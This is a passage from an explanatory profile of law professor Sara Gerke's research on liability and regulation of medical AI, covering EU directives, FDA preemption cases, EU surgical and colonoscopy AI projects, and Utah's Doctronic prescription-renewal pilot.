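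Suing the manufacturer is no easier. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. Even when they do, most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable, as Stanford's institute for human-centered AI explained in a policy brief based on 803 court cases. A safer design is hard to describe when you can't see how the model works. The patient also has to prove that a better tool would have caught the cancer and that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

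Alicia's own case would be easier, because an expert could trace the mistake to the training data.

### What the EU proposed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into their national law. The revised Product Liability Directive would make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if they had not been careless. The AI Liability Directive covered claims based on fault, such as one against a doctor. It would have given injured people access to information about some AI systems and, under certain conditions, let a court presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* describes these as the AI Liability Directive's two main safeguards.

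Duffourc and Gerke (2023) argued in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* that some patients would still be unable to recover damages from anyone. In an invented example, dermatologists miss ten of every hundred melanomas and a black-box tool misses two. The tool may not count as defective, because it is safer than a dermatologist. The doctor was not at fault for using it, so a presumption about what the fault caused would not help the two patients whose melanomas it missed.

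A tool that misses fewer cancers is an improvement, but if it is a black box, a patient may lose a lawsuit simply because nobody can tell whether the mistake was avoidable. Patients already go without compensation when careful treatment fails, but they can ask a human doctor to explain a decision, and a court can judge the explanation. Duffourc and Gerke were also concerned that if manufacturers and hospitals can't predict when they will be liable, it is harder for them to decide whether to make or use a beneficial system.

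In the 2024 article, Duffourc and Gerke drew four lessons for the United States:

- A broad law on AI liability will not solve some of the problems that black-box software causes in health care.
- Traditional ideas of human fault are hard to apply to it.
- Product liability law has to take account of its unusual features.
- Rules of evidence should help injured patients with what they can't realistically prove.

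The AI Liability Directive never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

The revised Product Liability Directive passed in October 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer that still controls the software after sale can also be liable for defects that arise later from an update or from what the software has learned.

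The new directive largely addresses the fourth lesson. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes the reform as freeing victims from having to prove a specific algorithmic defect. This is broadly right, but a patient who can't show that a defect was likely will still lose.

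Patients in the EU now have a better chance of winning a claim against the company that made the software, but claims against doctors remain under national law, so the problem of human fault is as difficult as it was in 2023. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that physicians are not automatically liable for a device's technical errors, and that the opacity of AI makes its mistakes nearly impossible for them to recognise.

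## What is her role at Illinois, and what is she working on now?

Gerke came to Illinois as an associate professor and Richard W. & Marie L. Corman Scholar, and she seems to have been promoted to full professor in spring 2026. *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, a piece from Emory University's Winship Cancer Institute about an article she published that April, still called her an associate professor, but Illinois listed her as a full professor by May. She is also a professor at Illinois's European Union Center and a research fellow in Copenhagen's CeBIL programme. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center lists her as a former fellow, and she does not appear to hold a visiting post at Harvard.

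At Illinois she teaches Torts, Health Law, and Food and Drug Law, and leads a group on health law and AI. In 2025 the National Academy of Medicine named her an Emerging Leader. She is also one of five University Scholars at Urbana-Champaign for 2026–27, an award worth $15,000 a year for three years, according to the College of Law's *Gerke named 2026-27 University Scholar*.

Gerke has advised several organisations on AI policy. She reviewed the World Health Organization's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health and was a subject matter expert for a 2024 report by the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors. Doctronic, a company whose prescription software she has since criticised, cited that report when it asked Utah for permission to operate.

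She also sits on the Bayer Bioethics Council. Bayer makes drugs, so this role is relevant to her work on drug regulation. In 2026, for example, she and two co-authors urged caution about the FDA's plan to make animal testing the exception within three to five years.

### CLASSICA and OperA

Surgeons can't always tell by eye whether a growth in the bowel is cancerous, and a biopsy samples only part of it. CLASSICA tests software meant to help them during surgery. The patient receives a fluorescent dye, a camera records how the tissue lights up, and the software uses the pattern to classify the tissue as cancerous or benign. The EU gave the project €6 million over four years, split among 11 partners from nine countries.

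Gerke leads the Illinois study of the legal and ethical questions the software raises. If the software labels cancerous tissue benign and the surgeon leaves some of it in the patient, a court would have to decide whether the surgeon was right to rely on the software and whether the manufacturer should pay.

Much of the legal work that CLASSICA has funded is about medical AI in general. *Medical AI and Tort Liability* (Cohen, Slottje and Gerke, 2024) deals mainly with American law. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke, Simon and Roman, 2025) is about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write a summary for the doctor to check. The paper notes that cancer has more than 400 types, each with its own terminology, so a scribe has many chances to make a mistake that affects treatment. Current scribes do not count as medical devices in the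 United States, which leaves doctors, hospitals and manufacturers to make sure the scribes work.

CLASSICA was due to end in April 2026 and probably did, unless the EU granted an extension. Gerke's law school profile still listed it as current that August, but such pages are often out of date.

OperA runs until August 2027 and concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen so the doctor can remove them before they turn into cancer. The project has 17 partners from 13 countries. Its funding is about €6 million, with €4.7 million from the EU and the rest from a British funder. Gerke leads the Illinois work on the project's legal and ethical questions.

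One of those questions is whether doctors who get used to AI become worse at finding polyps without it. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall.

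In *Human deskilling in medical artificial intelligence*, Gerke, Hassan and Mori (2026) ask whether the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that erode doctors' skills. None of the act's bans mentions loss of skill. Its ban on manipulative AI covers techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, a description that doesn't fit a polyp detector well. Its rules on human oversight are more relevant, because a doctor who can no longer find polyps alone will have trouble noticing when the software misses one.

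The act may soon matter less for medical devices. The European Commission has proposed removing them from the act's scope, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules*. The EU's device regulations would then become the main source of rules.

### When can a patient sue the manufacturer?

Gerke's earlier work with Price and Cohen was about doctors' liability. She turned to manufacturers in a *Science* article with David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University. *New case law and liability risks for manufacturers of medical AI* (2025) describes a problem that can end a patient's case before anyone asks whether the software was defective.

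The federal device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court has held that a state injury claim can count as such a requirement, because a manufacturer that loses has to change its product or keep paying damages. If the FDA has already set specific requirements for a device, federal law may therefore block the claim, which lawyers call preemption. Whether it does depends heavily on how the device reached the market.

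| FDA route | What the FDA does | Main decision | Can an injured patient sue the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Compares the device with one already on sale | *Medtronic v. Lohr* (Supreme Court, 1996) | Usually |
| Premarket approval | Examines the safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device in depth | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (Supreme Court, 2008) | Usually only if the manufacturer broke FDA requirements |
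| De Novo | Reviews a new type of low- or moderate-risk device and sets "special controls" for it | *Dickson v. Dexcom* (federal trial court, 2024) | **Unsettled** |

In *Lohr*, a patient sued over a pacemaker part cleared through 510(k). The Supreme Court let her case go ahead because the FDA had checked only that the device was equivalent to an older one and had not required a particular design. In *Riegel*, a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had examined that device in depth and the manufacturer could not change its design without permission, so the Court blocked the claims.

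*Dickson* concerned a glucose monitor that the FDA had authorized through De Novo. A federal court in Louisiana decided that the special controls for this type of monitor were specific enough to preempt the patient's claims.

The decision could matter a lot for AI, because a company with a truly new product often has to use De Novo. Alicia, the invented patient in Gerke's labelling article, could probably sue the maker of her mole-checking tool if the FDA had cleared it through 510(k). If the tool had gone through De Novo, the maker could cite *Dickson* and ask the court to dismiss her case, which might leave her able to sue only her dermatologist.

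One can reasonably argue for treating De Novo like premarket approval, since the FDA considers whether a De Novo device is safe and effective. But De Novo review is usually less demanding, so it seems odd to give a manufacturer similar protection for passing it.

*Dickson* does not bind other courts, and few AI devices have come through De Novo. The reasoning in *Dickson* could still apply more widely, because later products of the same type must meet the same special controls even if they use 510(k), and their manufacturers could ask for the same protection.

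### Utah's prescription pilot

States have taken very different approaches to AI that works without a clinician. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy without oversight from a licensed professional. Gerke told the university's Institute of Government and Public Affairs that chatbots are "designed to keep conversations flowing, not to ensure accuracy or safety".

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, by contrast, can suspend state rules for a company testing an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up, to let software renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

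A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs (Gerke and her co-authors use the figure 192), including antidepressants and treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of decreasing human review.

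| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, **before** it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Gerke, the Emory oncologist Ravi Parikh and I. Glenn Cohen criticised the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026. They described the software as working without human oversight of individual renewals after the first 250. Their description leaves out phase two, although a doctor who spots a mistake during that phase may be too late to stop the patient from taking the drug. Doctronic has also described phase two less strictly, as a check of 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

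### What Utah and Doctronic say

According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The company argues that prescription renewals, many of them routine, take up doctors' time, and that patients who run out of medicine while waiting can become seriously ill. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, said in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can safely cut costs and improve access in low-risk care.

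Gerke, Parikh and Cohen accept that automatic renewal may help in narrowly defined situations. But they doubt it will do much for the larger problem of people not taking their medicine, since many stop because of cost, side effects or a complicated regimen. Doctronic's own estimate gives some support to this, as its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including for patients who can't afford the drug.

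Their clinical worry is that patients' health can change between renewals. Gerke told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses. The original list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. Doctronic's software is supposed to ask about such tests and can't change the dose, but it relies partly on what the patient remembers and chooses to report.

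Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time is much less reassuring than it sounds. The figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures how often the treatment plans agreed. The study did not test prescription renewals, and the software's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases.

The pilot has since produced more relevant evidence. In its first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, but this counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The software referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in almost a third of those cases.

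These are good early results from a small sample. They show that doctors would mostly have made the same decision from the information the software collected, but not whether the software missed something an examination would have found.

### Is the software a medical device?

If Doctronic's software is a medical device, it would normally need FDA premarket review, even for a pilot. It does not appear to have had that review. Doctronic's executives declined to tell Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) whether they had sought the agency's permission.

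The company considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) likewise attributes the FDA's inaction largely to its not regulating medical practice. But the FDA does regulate the products used in medical practice. The federal statute protects a practitioner's freedom to use a "legally marketed" device, so the statute doesn't help a company whose device should have gone through review first.

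The 2016 exemption for software that advises clinicians, which Gerke had already criticised, also fits poorly. Doctronic can try to rely on it while a doctor approves every renewal, although its chatbot also deals directly with patients. By phase three, no professional would usually review the advice.

Gerke argues that a state waiver can't make an unproven medical technology lawful at the federal level. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is consistent with her view, since it leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

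### Who is a "practitioner licensed by law"?

Federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer it, which Gerke reads as requiring a licensed human. The prescriber must also authorize any refill. A drug dispensed in violation of these rules counts as misbranded, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

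Utah did not give the software a medical licence. It allowed the software to authorize renewals and promised not to enforce its own licensing rules against Doctronic. This weakens one reply Utah could make, that states decide who gets a medical licence.

Doctronic could also answer that the agreement allows a licensed doctor to be the named prescriber. This is fairly convincing in phase one, when a doctor approves each renewal, but much weaker in the later phases, when the named doctor may not have seen the case before the patient gets the drug.

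The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state permits it and the FDA authorizes it. Doctronic would therefore still need federal review, which it does not appear to have had.

### Where the pilot and the FDA stand

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

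Some of the early criticism has had an effect. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that Utah has now started an outside evaluation and that the terms were changed to clarify liability. The original agreement already preserved injured patients' right to seek compensation.

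The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human review as a plan. The software therefore seems to have done less on its own than early headlines suggested. The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026, counting from the last signature. It allows one extension of up to a year, but Utah does not appear to have announced whether it granted one.

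The FDA has taken no known enforcement action. Its January 2026 guidance kept oversight of software that substitutes for clinical judgment, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). In an August discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency asked whether systems that act on their own, with fewer chances for human review, need additional oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October. The discussion paper does not settle whether Doctronic's software is legal.

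Gerke, Parikh and Cohen warned that automatic renewals could lead to AI writing first prescriptions. By October, companies in Utah's sandbox were already moving into first prescriptions for acne. Utah has also asked its medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals for health AI pilots.
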